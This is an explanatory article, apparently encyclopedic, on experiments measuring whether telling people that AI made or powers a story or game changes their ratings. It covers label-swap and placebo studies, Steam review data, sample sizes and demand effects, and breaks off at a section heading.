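# Does Saying That AI Was Involved Change How People Rate Games and Stories?

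## The question and how it is tested

People who learn that artificial intelligence (AI) helped make a story or a video game often judge it differently, and since about 2015 researchers have been trying to measure by how much. In the simplest version of the experiment, two readers get the same story of a few hundred words, one copy credited to a human author and the other to an AI, and both score it from 1 to 7. If the reader who saw the AI credit scores it lower, the text can't be the reason, because both copies were identical. But the two readers might just have different tastes, so real experiments recruit hundreds of people and randomly assign which credit each one sees.

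AI disclosure means telling an audience that AI wrote or helped to make a work. Believed authorship is who the reader or player thinks made it, whether or not they are right. What people are told and what they believe often differ. A reader can skip the author line, doubt it, or, if there is none, decide from the style that AI was responsible.

Enjoyment and quality are the simplest things to ask about, but many researchers also want to know how far the work drew people in. For games, they usually measure immersion, which Denisova and Cairns (2015), in *The Placebo Effect in Digital Games*, describe as deep involvement in which players forget everyday worries, lose track of time and grow less aware of their surroundings. The standard questionnaire comes from Jennett, Cox and colleagues (2008), in *Measuring and Defining the Experience of Immersion in Games*. After a session, players mark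 how far they agree with statements such as "I lost track of time". The usual version has 31 statements. Cutting, Aung and colleagues (2025) shortened it to 11 in *The development and validation of the Immersion Experience Questionnaire Short Form (IEQ-SF)*. Immersion comes in degrees and doesn't require a lifelike world. Jennett and colleagues point out that an immersed player may still remember there is a bus to catch, and that Tetris can absorb people who never feel they are inside a world of falling blocks.

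For stories, the counterpart is narrative transportation, a reader's sense of being carried into the story, with attention, feelings and mental images all focused on its events. *The Transportation Scale* (Appel, Gnambs and colleagues, 2015) presents a short scale of six statements, such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it". Readers answer each from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much).

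Both questionnaires ask people to describe an experience they have just had. An author line might change how absorbed readers were, or only how absorbed they are willing to admit they were, and the score would look the same either way.

### Two effects in one comparison

Suppose a researcher adds a second story, this one really written by AI, and shows each story under each label. The average ratings below are invented.

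| | Label: written by a person | Label: written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Text really by a person | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Text really by AI | 5.1 | 4.8 |

Along either row, the text stays the same and the rating falls by 0.3 when the label changes. This is the label effect, the change in ratings caused by the stated author alone. A label effect that lowers ratings of work credited to AI is called an AI disclosure penalty. Down either column, the label stays the same and the rating rises by 0.1 when the text changes, which is the source effect. Readers in this made-up case slightly prefer the AI's prose but rate either text lower when it is credited to AI.

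The obvious study compares the human story credited to a person with the AI story credited to AI, which mixes the effect of the label with the effect of the writing. The difference is 4.8 − 5.0 = −0.2. A publisher might want this number, since it is the difference audiences would report if authorship were always labelled honestly. But it understates the 0.3-point label penalty by a third, and a reader who used it to judge the writing would conclude that the AI wrote worse, when here it wrote slightly better. If the AI's text had been better by 0.3, the difference would have been zero, and the researcher might have wrongly concluded that audiences don't care who the author is.

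In the invented numbers, the AI label lowers the rating by 0.3 whichever text it is attached to, but real ratings might not follow that pattern. Readers might overlook the label on a good story and mark down a dull one for it, or a false label might seem at odds with the prose. Only an experiment that tests all four combinations of text and label can detect such differences. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, ran such an experiment with real and AI-made pictures of faces, shown under an AI label, a human label or no label. They argue that earlier studies tended to vary either the picture or the label and neglect the other. Changing only the picture leaves viewers' beliefs about it uncontrolled, and changing only the label doesn't show how people respond to the two kinds of picture.

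### Four kinds of evidence

Most of the controlled evidence on stories comes from label-swap experiments, which show everyone identical work and assign the stated author at random. *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) used two stories of about 200 words written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. Some readers saw "Author: J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer" above the text, some saw "Author: Claude, an AI system specialized in creative writing", and some saw no author line. *Creative Artificial Intelligence and Narrative Transportation* (Messingschlager and Appel, 2022) used stories by human writers and credited them to a person or to an AI. Because the labels are assigned at random, a reliable difference between the groups can be attributed to the label. The method requires deceiving some readers, and Messingschlager and Appel told theirs the truth in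 a debriefing at the end.

Two author labels seldom differ by only one word, so it is hard to tell which part of the label affected the ratings. The name "J. Taylor", for example, suggests a person and apparently also a professional. Messingschlager and Appel gave readers a longer introduction to the AI than to the human author, and acknowledged this as a limitation. Each label effect therefore applies to the particular wordings compared. A label-swap experiment also can't show whether AI writes better or worse than people, because everyone read the same text.

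In a blind comparison, the researcher shows readers real human work and real AI work without labels and compares the ratings. This comes close to measuring the source effect, with two complications. Without labels, readers still form suspicions about the source, which may affect their ratings. The choice of texts matters even more. In the first of Messingschlager and Appel's experiments, two stories by human writers differed by about half a point on the seven-point transportation scale. A gap of 0.1 between one human story and one AI story is therefore next to no evidence about human and AI writing in general. Comparing the two requires many texts of each kind and a defensible way of choosing them. Setting the best of an AI's fifty attempts against a random amateur's only attempt, for example, would favour the AI from the start.

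In a third kind of study, people guess who made a work, and researchers compare the guesses with the ratings. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was made by a person or by AI, and were then asked to name a favourite. Studies like this show how well people can tell the difference. They are also closer to ordinary life than labelled experiments, because art rarely comes with a label anyone can trust. But the results are hard to interpret when believing that a person made a picture goes with liking it, as it did here. Chen and colleagues list four explanations. The belief may make the picture more enjoyable. People who are moved by a picture may take the feeling as a sign that a person made it. Something in the picture, such as an air of intention, may raise both judgments. Or people may like their answers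 to match. The viewers formed their beliefs themselves, so researchers can't treat the pattern as a label effect.

Market data come from people spending their own money outside a research setting. Steam, an online shop for PC games, has required developers to report AI-generated content since January 2024 and displays a notice on games that contain it. The notice covers generative AI, meaning models that learn from existing works and produce text, images, sound or code. Bazzaz and Cooper (2026), in *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games*, collected 508,192 English-language reviews and compared games carrying the notice with games that players had tagged for procedural generation, which creates content from designer-written rules and chance.

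The AI notices were not assigned at random, and the two groups of games differ in other ways. Paid games with an AI notice cost $10.23 on average, against $14.70 for paid procedural games. Casual games made up 29% of the AI-notice group and 13% of the procedural group. About 28% of reviews of AI-notice games were for Early Access releases, which are sold unfinished, compared with 18% for procedural games. A worse reception might therefore reflect players' views of AI, or of cheap, unfinished games. Developers also report their own AI use, so the AI group leaves out games whose developers used AI without disclosing it. In the table's terms, market data compare honest labels on different works, and differences in price, genre and polish also affect the comparison.

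### How many readers it takes

Whether a drop of 0.3 is large depends on how much readers disagree with one another. The standard deviation measures this spread and is roughly the typical distance of a single rating from the average. Todasco and Cesare's ratings had standard deviations between 1.28 and 1.54 on a seven-point scale, and Messingschlager and Appel report 1.29 for transportation, so 1.4 is a realistic figure for the invented example. Dividing the drop by the standard deviation gives the standardised effect size, *d*, which here is 0.3 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 0.21. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Standardising lets researchers compare a result on a five-point scale with one on a hundred-point scale.

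Small effects need a lot of people. The usual formula for comparing two groups, as in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, is

n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

The 1.96 reflects the convention of accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. With *d* at 0.3 ÷ 1.4, the study needs about 340 readers per group, or about 680 in all. Halving the effect quadruples the number needed, and the source effect of 0.1 in the example, a third as large, would require about 3,100 readers per group.

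An experiment with 85 readers per group, roughly what Todasco and Cesare had, would miss a true drop of 0.3 about seven times in ten. They say their sample could detect medium effects but not small ones. At that size, a measured drop must reach about 0.42 to be significant at the 5% level, so any study that finds a significant drop will have overstated the true 0.3. Null results and large effects from small samples are therefore both somewhat suspect.

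Testing whether the label lowers ratings of one text more than another takes even more readers. If the label lowered the human text's rating by 0.3 and left the AI text's unchanged, detecting that difference would take about 680 readers in each of the four cells, or about 2,700 in total. Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, criticizes psychologists for still running studies far too small for questions of this kind.

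### Readers who guess the purpose

Many of these experiments recruit through online platforms such as Prolific, where people answer surveys for money. Some participants have completed hundreds of studies. A line crediting the story to an AI is an obvious hint, and the questions about quality usually follow immediately. Experienced participants can work out what the researcher is looking for and have some reason to provide it, since a rejected answer damages their standing on the platform. Psychologists call the resulting distortion a demand effect.

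Showing each reader only one label helps hide the study's purpose, because someone who rates a "human" story and then an "AI" story is likely to guess it. Researchers also describe the study vaguely. Messingschlager and Appel told participants in their first experiment only that it was about reactions to short stories.

Researchers disagree about whether guessing the hypothesis changes participants' answers. Some experimenters have tested this by telling participants the hypothesis. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* reports an average shift towards the hypothesis of 0.21 standard deviations across 252 results from 52 such studies. That is as big as the label effect in the invented example. The results varied widely, and in some settings people moved away from the hypothesis.

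Most of those studies took place in person, often with students. Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026), in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, ran the same kind of test with 2,252 people on Prolific. In one experiment participants divided a dollar with a stranger, and some first read that the researchers expected them to be generous. Of those who read this hint, 57% thought generosity was the hypothesis, compared with 14% of those who did not. People who got the hint gave away 35 cents on average and the others gave 32, a difference well within chance. Woodley and colleagues conclude that demand effects in such online studies mostly stay below 0.20.

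That is reassuring about a label effect of half a standard deviation, but much less reassuring about one of 0.2. None of the three experiments concerned AI, and people who care about a topic may behave differently. Woodley and colleagues cite a study in which habitual players of violent games played down their own aggression when they thought the researchers wanted to link the two. A reader with firm views on AI could push the rating in either direction. Some researchers therefore ask at the end what participants thought the study was about, or use a four-statement scale that includes "I had a good idea about what the hypotheses were in this research". In *Thought probes during prospective memory encoding*, an average answer below 4 out of 7 counts as a sign that participants did not know the hypotheses.

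### Readers who miss the label

The opposite failure, in which participants cannot correctly report the stated author, is at least as common. Todasco and Cesare put the author line directly above a story that takes about a minute to read, and 43 of their 300 participants could not correctly name the stated author afterwards. All but one of those 43 passed a question about the plot. In Messingschlager and Appel's first experiment, 71 of 423 participants failed a similar check about the author.

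Readers who miss the label make its effect look smaller. If one in seven misses it and responds as if there were no label, a true drop of 0.3 shrinks to an average of about 0.26, and the number of readers needed rises from about 340 per group to about 465. Researchers usually drop the people who fail a check of whether they noticed the label. But random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, and removing people afterwards can make them different again. In Todasco and Cesare's experiment, 27% of the readers who saw one of the two stories under the human label failed the check, compared with 12% of all other readers, so those who passed in that group were a more selected sample.

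In their second experiment, Messingschlager and Appel asked participants about the author before the story began and showed the information again to anyone who answered incorrectly. This avoids excluding participants, but it also draws their attention to the authorship information, which the researcher would prefer they not puzzle over. Passing the check also doesn't establish that participants believed the information, since a reader can correctly recall the name J. Taylor and still suspect that a chatbot wrote the story.

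Which readers to count depends on the question. The drop in ratings among people who noticed the label is a better measure of how readers feel about AI authorship. For a publisher deciding whether to print the label, the average over all readers, including those who skip it, is more useful.

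## 2015–2023: players told that a game uses adaptive AI

The game experiments began in 2015, when Denisova and Cairns falsely told players that a game had adaptive AI, software that tracks how well a player is doing and adjusts the game to suit. They suspected that playtesters, who try unfinished games and give their opinions, enjoy a game more simply because they have heard about a new feature. They chose adaptive AI partly because players can't easily tell whether it is there. Players can check a claim about better graphics by looking at the screen, but if food appears near a struggling player, it is hard to tell whether the game adapted or the food was there by chance.

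The experiment used Don't Starve, a commercial survival game in which the player gathers materials, builds tools and fends off monsters on an unfamiliar map. The game randomly generates a new map for every session. Following a script, the experimenter told players that the version "with adaptive AI" would use their performance to generate a world that matched their skill. The explanation was deliberately vague about what would change, so that players could imagine the rest. In fact, every session used the ordinary random maps.

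In the first experiment, 21 students played for 20 minutes with the supposed AI and 20 minutes without it, in varying order, and filled in the immersion questionnaire after each session. Scores, which can range from 31 to 155, averaged 119.9 with the supposed AI and 111.9 without it. To reduce the risk of a demand effect, Denisova and Cairns then recruited 40 new players who each played only one full session. Of these, 20 heard the explanation of the AI beforehand and 20 heard nothing about an AI. Their average scores were 124.2 and 116.0, again a gap of about eight points.

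In the second experiment that gap is about 0.78 standard deviations, which is large. But with 20 players per group, a gap had to reach about 0.64 to be significant, so the true effect is probably smaller. According to the text, the AI group enjoyed the game more, but the printed averages show the opposite (4.25 for that group and 4.60 for the other). The difference was not significant.

Players who had heard the explanation also agreed more that the game's behaviour changed when they did too well or too badly, rating that statement 3.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.9 among the others. One player in the first experiment thought the AI had provided "a safer environment", and another thought it was there "to make me adapt fast or die". Eleven of the 21 found the AI session harder and ten found it easier, about the split that random maps would produce, but players in both groups attributed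 the difference to the AI. All 21 were surprised to learn the truth afterwards. The claim seemed to have the most effect on people who had never heard of adaptive AI, but there were only five of them.

### The claim with and without the real feature

The 2015 experiments did not show what happens when the claim is true. Players who know that a game is helping them might find the help unfair, or expect more help than they get. In *Player experience and deceptive expectations of difficulty adaptation in digital games* (2019), Denisova and Cairns independently varied whether players were told that a game adapted and whether it actually did, using two games whose code they controlled.

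Denisova and Cairns modified one game, Nightmares, from a programming tutorial. The player has 90 seconds to shoot zombie toys. For half of the 120 players, the timer ran faster or slower depending on their score. Within each half, a third of the players were told nothing about this, a third were told that the timer adjusted to their performance, and a third were told how it adjusted. They wrote the other game, Trick or Treat, for the study. The player collects sweets through five levels while avoiding monsters, and in the adaptive version a good level makes the next one harder and a death makes the retry easier. Sixty players took part, and half of them were told about the adaptation, whether or not their version had it.

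In both games, the real adaptation raised immersion, and so did telling players that the game adapted. In Trick or Treat the two effects were about the same size, roughly 0.8 standard deviations each, calculated from the published test statistics. In Nightmares, players given a full explanation of the timer were significantly more immersed than players told nothing, although Denisova and Cairns had predicted that detailed knowledge of the timer would spoil the effect. The increase from the vaguer claim was not statistically significant.

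The claim's effect in Nightmares was nearly the same whether or not the clock really adapted. For Trick or Treat, Denisova and Cairns also report no significant difference in the claim's effect between the adaptive and ordinary versions (*p* = 0.18), and conclude that the claim and the feature work independently. Trick or Treat is weaker evidence for that than it sounds, because its test statistic implies that the claim's effect differed between the two versions by about 0.7 standard deviations, nearly as much as the effect itself. With 15 players in each group, a difference that size can easily arise by chance, but the experiment can't rule out that the claim works much better in one version than in the other. Neither game, though, shows any sign that telling players about an adaptation cancels its benefit.

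The effect also lasted as long as anyone measured it, though only within a single short session. Trick or Treat players filled in the questionnaire after 10 minutes and again after 20, and the claim made about as much difference both times. Both games mainly test dexterity, and Denisova and Cairns caution that players of story-driven games might respond differently. Nightmares players were told about a timer that adjusts to them, so the promise of a game that adapts to the player may matter more than the word "AI".

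### From the claim to the experience

Players of Don't Starve probably experienced something like the placebo effect, in which a patient feels better after taking a sugar pill because they expect to. An experimenter, who presumably knows, says that the game will adapt, so the player expects a better session and watches for signs of adaptation. A survival game has plenty of events that could be signs. When a lone spider ran away on the first night and a group of three charged on the second, one player took it as a change of tactics. Spiders that behave normally are easier to forget. By the end, the player has built a story about what the AI was doing by paying close attention for 20 minutes.

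That attention may be real immersion rather than politeness towards the experimenter. In the first 2015 experiment, the gains were clearest in mental involvement and in losing track of the outside world. Denisova and Cairns suggest that players thought harder about the game as they tried to work out the adaptation. The Nightmares scores also fit this explanation. Players who knew nothing of the timer averaged 336 points, compared with 408 for those given the short description and 384 for those given the full one. Some said they had tried to use the timer to gain time, so the claim changed how they played as well as what they wrote on the form. In Trick or Treat, however, players who heard the claim completed no more levels than the others.

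Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, measured people's expectations before and after a task. They asked people online to unscramble words and told some of them that an AI would adjust the difficulty by reading their stress from a webcam. No AI was involved. In the experiment where each person tried both conditions (75 people after exclusions), participants expected to solve 24.4 of 40 puzzles with the supposed AI and 21.1 without it. They solved 61.2% with it and 60.8% without. Afterward, they still rated their performance higher in the AI condition.

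In a larger experiment with 255 people, who each tried one condition, the webcam story did not reliably raise expectations. A simpler story did, in which the AI made puzzles easier after mistakes and harder after correct answers. Participants could have discovered that this was false by watching what followed their errors, but they believed it anyway. Kosch and colleagues suggest confirmation bias, since an easy puzzle after a mistake seems to confirm the story and a hard one makes less of an impression.

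On average, people did not improve at the word puzzles with the AI. Those who expected more help from it tended to improve more (a correlation of 0.28), but this does not show that their expectations caused the improvement.

Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, tried to produce the opposite of a placebo effect. They told half of their 64 participants that the AI was unreliable and had worsened earlier users' performance and raised their stress, and the other half that it improved performance and reduced stress. Everyone then did 400 rounds of a task in which a letter flashed up for a twentieth of a second and they picked which of two letters it was. The screen said that the AI was active for half the rounds and inactive for the other half, though again there was no AI.

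Both groups expected to do better with the AI on, and both did slightly better. Responses took 604 milliseconds on average with the supposed AI and 611 without it, and accuracy was 90.1% with it and 89.4% without. The negative description of the AI had no detectable effect on speed or accuracy.

This result differs from that of Kosch and colleagues, who found no change in performance, mostly because their study was less precise. Their two-condition experiment could detect only gains of about three percentage points or more, and the accuracy gain in the letter task was under one. The speed-up of about 1% was detectable only because each person responded hundreds of times, and it would hardly matter to someone using the system.

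The sharper disagreement is over where the expectations come from. Kosch and colleagues attribute them to what the researcher says about the system, whereas Kloft and colleagues conclude that people already believe in AI and that a negative description doesn't change that belief. Their online follow-up weakens that conclusion. Ninety people read the negative description, and about half of them had to answer questions about it correctly before going on. That half still tended to expect better performance overall (4.6 on a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral, compared with 5.1 for the others), but no longer expected to get more answers right. Some of the optimism may therefore have come from people who skimmed the description.

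The letter task also produced evidence against explanations based on belief. Only 27 of the 64 participants said afterwards that they had fully believed in the AI, and the speed-up was no larger among them than among the doubters. However, the researchers asked only after revealing the deception, when participants may have been tempted to say they had seen through it.

Higher expectations do not always lead to better ratings after use. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) had 28 students click on targets with an ordinary office mouse, sometimes telling them it was AI-assisted. The AI description raised expected performance from 3.6 to about 5.6 out of 7. Afterwards, neither ratings of workload and usability nor measured speed and accuracy improved reliably, though several students said in interviews that the "AI"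 mouse was smoother or faster. The description may have had little effect after use because people already know what a mouse feels like.

A claim can backfire. Kosch and colleagues describe an experiment by Michalco and others in which players who first saw high ratings for a game judged it more harshly if it turned out to be unenjoyable. Don't Starve was close to an ideal setting for a false claim of adaptive AI because its maps are random, so almost nothing that happened could disprove the claim.

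### AI as a feature and AI as an author

These experiments presented AI as a feature that would act on the player's behalf during the session. None of them told players that an AI had written or drawn what they saw. A credit that names AI as the author gives players no reason to expect such help. It identifies where the work came from and usually implies that a person didn't make it.

In the second experiment of the 2015 study, both groups played on maps that a program had made at random. Telling players that an adaptive AI shaped the map made it sound responsive to them instead of random, and took no credit from a human designer. Saying that AI was involved in a short story means something different, because most readers assume that a person wrote it.

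Players' own reasons roughly follow this division. *It depends on where AI is used* (2026) sorts players' comments on several uses of AI in games into themes. For AI that adjusts difficulty, the worries include a disrupted rhythm and a smaller sense of achievement, which are complaints about how the game plays. For AI-generated narrative, one theme is a lack of human creative input, originality or emotional depth. The division isn't clean, though, since some players also say that AI narratives make a game more immersive.

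People who sell AI characters make the same distinction. In PC Gamer's *Company that makes generative AI-powered NPCs*, Thomas Keane, co-founder of the studio Meaning Machine, says that players "kick back at AI that is taking away from creativity" but respond very differently when it powers new kinds of interaction. Keane has a commercial interest in this claim, but some players do praise AI-driven dialogue in their Steam reviews.

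Characters that run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are both a game feature and an example of AI-written content. A shopkeeper, for instance, can answer whatever the player types, and no human wrote the replies. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Open-Ended Interaction*, compared such characters with scripted ones among 130 players of a game they had built. The language-model characters gave players a greater sense of autonomy but lowered usability and trust, and overall experience did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.195). That experiment tested the feature itself. To test the effect of saying that AI was involved, researchers would have to give everyone the same dialogue and change only what they say about it.

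*Exploring the (Placebo) Effect of an AI-Powered Dialogue System on Player Experience*, a 2025 paper by Sridharan, Villa, Denisova and Pirker, comes closest to repeating the 2015 experiments, but with AI dialogue. Denisova also led the original experiments. This time, according to von Felten and colleagues, players rated the narrative more highly when they believed a human had written it.

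## 2022–2024: the same stories credited to a person or to an AI

Researchers had found a similar preference for human authors in short stories a few years earlier. The first wave of these experiments ran from 2022 to 2024, as AI writing became widely available through chatbots, so it matters which model each study used. Messingschlager and Appel, whose paper was accepted in April 2022, used no model. People wrote all their stories, and only the introduction mentioned an AI author. Rachel Son and three colleagues at the University of Florida used ChatGPT, according to *AI- or Human-Written Scripts?*, from the university's College of Journalism and Communications. Chu and Liu (2024), in *Can AI tell good stories?*, used GPT-4, then the newest model behind ChatGPT. Marco, Rello and Gonzalo (2024), in *Small Language Models can Outperform Humans in Short Creative Writing*, trained BART-large,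 a much smaller model from 2019. Appel, Malecki and colleagues published *I, ChatGPT* in 2025 but collected its AI stories from GPT-3.5 in September 2023.

| Study | Texts really by AI | Texts really by people | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messingschlager and Appel | none | six short stories or openings | 325 and 489 |
| University of Florida script study | one ChatGPT story | the same story, reworked by the researchers | 260 |
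| Chu and Liu | GPT-4 versions of three stories | three stories from earlier research | over 2,000 |
| Marco and colleagues | 60 film synopses by BART-large | 60 synopses of real films | 68 |
| Appel and colleagues | 100 GPT-3.5 stories | 100 stories by students | 380 |

### Changing only the author

For their first experiment, Messingschlager and Appel recruited German speakers through social networks and research websites. The 325 whose answers they analysed averaged about 28 years old, and three quarters were women. Each read one of two stories, both under 400 words, about either a couple saying a last goodbye or a couple who oversleep and rush for a flight. Before the story, half the participants read that its author was Mika Beck, a woman born in 1956 who had studied at Dartmouth College in the United States. The others read that an AI had written it, that the term "AI" dates from 1956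 at Dartmouth, and that creative AIs use algorithms to make new stories from the structures of existing ones.

On the seven-point transportation scale, the stories averaged 4.91 when credited to Beck and 4.35 when credited to the AI, a drop of 0.45 standard deviations. The drop was about the same for both stories. The second experiment used four new stories, in English, and 489 Americans from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The averages were 5.16 and 4.61, a drop of almost the same size.

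The similar results make it less worrying that the first experiment excluded everyone who could not name the supposed author afterwards. In the second, readers who got the author wrong saw the information again before the story began, and the label still lowered ratings by as much. The drop is also more than twice the demand effect that Woodley and colleagues thought plausible in online studies.

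The first experiment also asked about sharing and eeriness. Readers had little wish to share either story (1.79 out of 5 on average), and the label made no significant difference (*p* = 0.14). Messingschlager and Appel had predicted that an AI author would make the reading eerier, much as robots that look almost human put people off. Instead, eeriness was lower with the AI label (2.04 out of 5) than with the human one (2.26), a barely significant difference (*p* = 0.049). They suggest, after the fact, that readers were rating the story's eeriness without thinking about its author. More absorbed readers reported more eeriness (a correlation of 0.25), so a label that makes a story less absorbing might also make it less eerie. The measure was probably crude, since readers found the missed alarm clock eerier than the last goodbye.

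### Robots in the plot

Messingschlager and Appel's second experiment tested whether science fiction would change the result. They thought readers might accept a machine as a plausible author of a story about machines, but also that robots in a story might keep readers aware that an AI had supposedly written it. Two of the four stories were science fiction, one about a girl who talks to a sentient robot and one about a woman sent to a wasteland called Robot Country. The other two were about a restaurant dancer and a noisy family dinner.

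For the everyday stories, transportation fell from 5.35 under the human name to 4.54 under the AI label. The paper reports this as a drop of 0.45 standard deviations, but the published averages and spreads imply about 0.64. For science fiction, it fell from 4.97 to 4.67, or about 0.24 standard deviations, which was not quite significant (*p* = 0.06). The difference between the genres was significant (*p* = 0.03).

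So genre did change the result, but the abstract goes too far in stating that transportation into science fiction "did not differ" by author. With about 124 readers per group, the experiment would miss a true effect of 0.24 about half the time. Messingschlager and Appel's explanation, that readers think an AI better suited to stories of the future, fits the data only loosely. If it were right, AI-credited stories should have scored higher when they were science fiction, but they gained only 0.13 points, which is well within chance. Most of the narrowing between human-credited and AI-credited stories came from the human-credited ones, which scored 0.38 lower when they were science fiction. Two stories per genre can't settle the matter, and a later series of sixteen experiments on AI-credited writing tests the label much more broadly.

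Readers' own attitudes seemed to matter less than the plot. People who felt warmly about AI were more absorbed in general, but the AI label reduced their absorption nearly as much as it did everyone else's. This penalty shrank by an estimated 0.14 points for each standard deviation of warmth, with a margin of error of about 0.26 either way, so it could still be considerably smaller among AI enthusiasts. In the first experiment, openness to experience and affinity for technology also made no detectable difference to the penalty.

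The prediction drew on earlier research in which people credited machines with some ability to plan but very little ability to feel. Readers who think this way will expect an emotionally thin story from an AI, and earlier experiments had found that low expectations, such as those created by a bad review, make stories less absorbing. Messingschlager and Appel did not ask readers what they expected, because the question itself might have changed how they read the story, so this part of the explanation is untested.

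Expectations can also change with time and place. *Generative Artificial Intelligence as Creative Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 handbook chapter by Appel, Messingschlager and colleagues, describes a 2023 dissertation by Reed in which knowing that an AI had written contemporary short stories changed neither how absorbed readers were in the stories nor how creative they rated them. In a 2020 study by Wu and colleagues, also described in the chapter, Chinese readers rated AI-written poems higher when told that an AI had written them, while American readers considered the AI a less competent poet. The chapter suggests that attitudes shift as people get used to the tools. If so, the 2022 figures reflect attitudes at that time.

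### When an AI really wrote one version

Messingschlager and Appel could not measure the effect of who actually wrote a story, because none of their stories was written by an AI. Son and colleagues varied both the text and the label. They asked ChatGPT for a 1,000-word short story, then rewrote it themselves, keeping the plot and adding metaphors, similes and vivid images. Each of 260 American adults read one version, labelled as written by a human or a bot. The sample size comes from the Institute for Public Relations' *Do People Like Scripts Written by Humans or AI Better?*. The researchers described their subject as machine script writers, but participants read prose fiction.

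Readers of the two versions did not differ significantly in how well they understood the story, how much it held their attention, how present they felt in it or how much it moved them, and they enjoyed the versions about equally. But the label did affect enjoyment, as readers enjoyed the story more when they thought a human had written it. The label's effect on engagement was less clear. *Scholars Explore Audience Perception of Machine Script Writers, and Streaming Media Psychology* (University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications, 2023) quotes the researchers as finding that it predicted engagement "to some extent".

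The study found no source effect, but that is weak evidence about how human and AI writing compare. With 260 readers split into two groups, it had a good chance of detecting only a gap of about 0.35 standard deviations or more. The "human" story was also ChatGPT's plot with a literary polish, so nobody read a story that a person had invented, and the comparison tests whether extra imagery makes readers more engaged.

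Chu and Liu took stories that people had written for earlier social-science research and had ChatGPT produce its own versions from those studies' descriptions and materials. According to Live Science's *We are instinctively turned off by stories labeled 'AI-generated'*, one story was about 1,100 words long and the other two, both on health, were about 480 each. More than 2,000 people took part in three preregistered experiments, meaning the researchers had recorded their plans in advance. Half the labels named an AI as the author and half named a human, regardless of who had written the text.

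The AI label lowered transportation, raised counterarguing (objecting to a story while reading it), and made readers less likely to hold the beliefs the story supported. The last effect matters most to a public health agency. Chu has suggested using AI to write stories that encourage vaccination, and a reader who objects to such a story is less likely to act on it.

The effect of who actually wrote the story was less consistent, and accounts of it conflict. In the Discover Magazine article *Your Next Favorite Story Won't Be Written by AI*, Chu and Liu wrote that participants in the three experiments generally found the human stories more transporting, whatever the label. The University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) gives the same impression. According to the paper's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI-Written Stories Rated Lower Due to Bias,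 Not Quality*, the AI version was less transporting than the human one in the second experiment, and the two were similar in the first and third.

Both descriptions could be right if the human stories scored slightly higher every time and only the second gap was large enough to be significant. The abstract is the better guide, though, and it supports a clear advantage for the human text in one of the three comparisons. The human texts were also research materials, chosen for their use in experiments and health campaigns, so matching them is easier than matching a good published story.

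Readers argued less with the AI version than with the human one in the first and third experiments, and about equally in the second. Chu and Liu attributed this to the model's fluent, logically connected prose. But the AI label made readers argue more, so a researcher who compared only honestly labelled stories might have found little difference in counterarguing.

### Sixty synopses in a row

In the story experiments so far, each person read one story by one stated author. Marco and colleagues had 68 students on an international business master's course each rate 60 film synopses, half by people and half by AI. The researchers trained BART-large on about 42,000 existing synopses to write new ones from titles. The human synopses described real but little-known films and came mostly from Wikipedia and film databases. The students scored each synopsis from 0 to 4 on six qualities, including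 readability, creativity and attractiveness (whether it made them want to see the film). No student saw both the human and the AI synopsis for the same title.

One group knew that a computer had written some of the synopses but not which ones. A second group saw the true author of each. A third group read, falsely, that AI had written them all.

| Average score, 0 to 4 | Authors hidden | Authors revealed | "All by AI" |
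|---|---|---|---|
| AI synopses, overall | 2.11 | 1.98 | 2.15 |
| Human synopses, overall | 1.85 | 1.88 | 1.93 |
| AI synopses, readability | 3.04 | 2.70 | 2.78 |
| Human synopses, readability | 2.49 | 2.42 | 2.34 |
| AI synopses, creativity | 1.41 | 1.46 | 1.72 |
| Human synopses, creativity | 1.46 | 1.53 | 1.76 |

When readers didn't know who had written the synopses, they rated the AI ones 14% higher overall and higher on every quality except creativity, where the small human lead was not statistically significant. This source effect favours the AI, but the human synopses were modest competition. Marco and colleagues regard them as typical of average fiction writers, yet someone summarising an obscure film for Wikipedia is mostly trying to record the plot.

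Revealing who wrote each synopsis lowered the overall ratings of the AI ones by 6% and left those of the human ones almost unchanged. The AI synopses still rated higher, but their lead fell from 0.26 points to 0.11. Readers who thought that AI had written everything rated both kinds lower for readability, as if they expected clumsy prose, but about a fifth higher for creativity. They also found the AI synopses 16% more attractive and the human ones 26% more attractive, and neither kind's overall rating fell.

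Marco and colleagues think the difference depends on what readers compare the AI with. To score a synopsis 2 out of 4 for creativity, readers need some idea of what deserves a 4. When human and AI synopses alternate under accurate labels, readers can use the human work as the standard and are more likely to treat the AI as a competitor. When readers believe a machine wrote everything, they rely on what they thought machines could do. In the early 2020s that was often not much, so a decent film idea could be a pleasant surprise, and some of the students did express surprise or admiration.

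If this is right, the size of the penalty depends on where people meet an AI label. A magazine that mixes labelled AI and human stories would invite the comparison, but a website that publishes only AI stories would not. The penalty doesn't require a comparison within the study, though, because Messingschlager and Appel's readers each saw a single story under a single label and still rated the AI lower. Perhaps one story labelled as AI still stands out against all the human stories a person has read, and it takes dozens in a row before AI authorship seems normal. The studies also measured different things, and a reader can be impressed that a computer came up with a plot without being drawn into it.

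The contrast also rests on a small sample of 68 students in three groups, or about 23 per group. The significance tests pair scores for the same synopsis from different groups, so they show that scores shifted across many synopses, but they can't rule out that one group of students happened to mark differently. General generosity in the third group can't fully explain the pattern, since its readability scores went down, but a group that happened to be easily entertained would produce some of it.

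### A hundred prompts without a label

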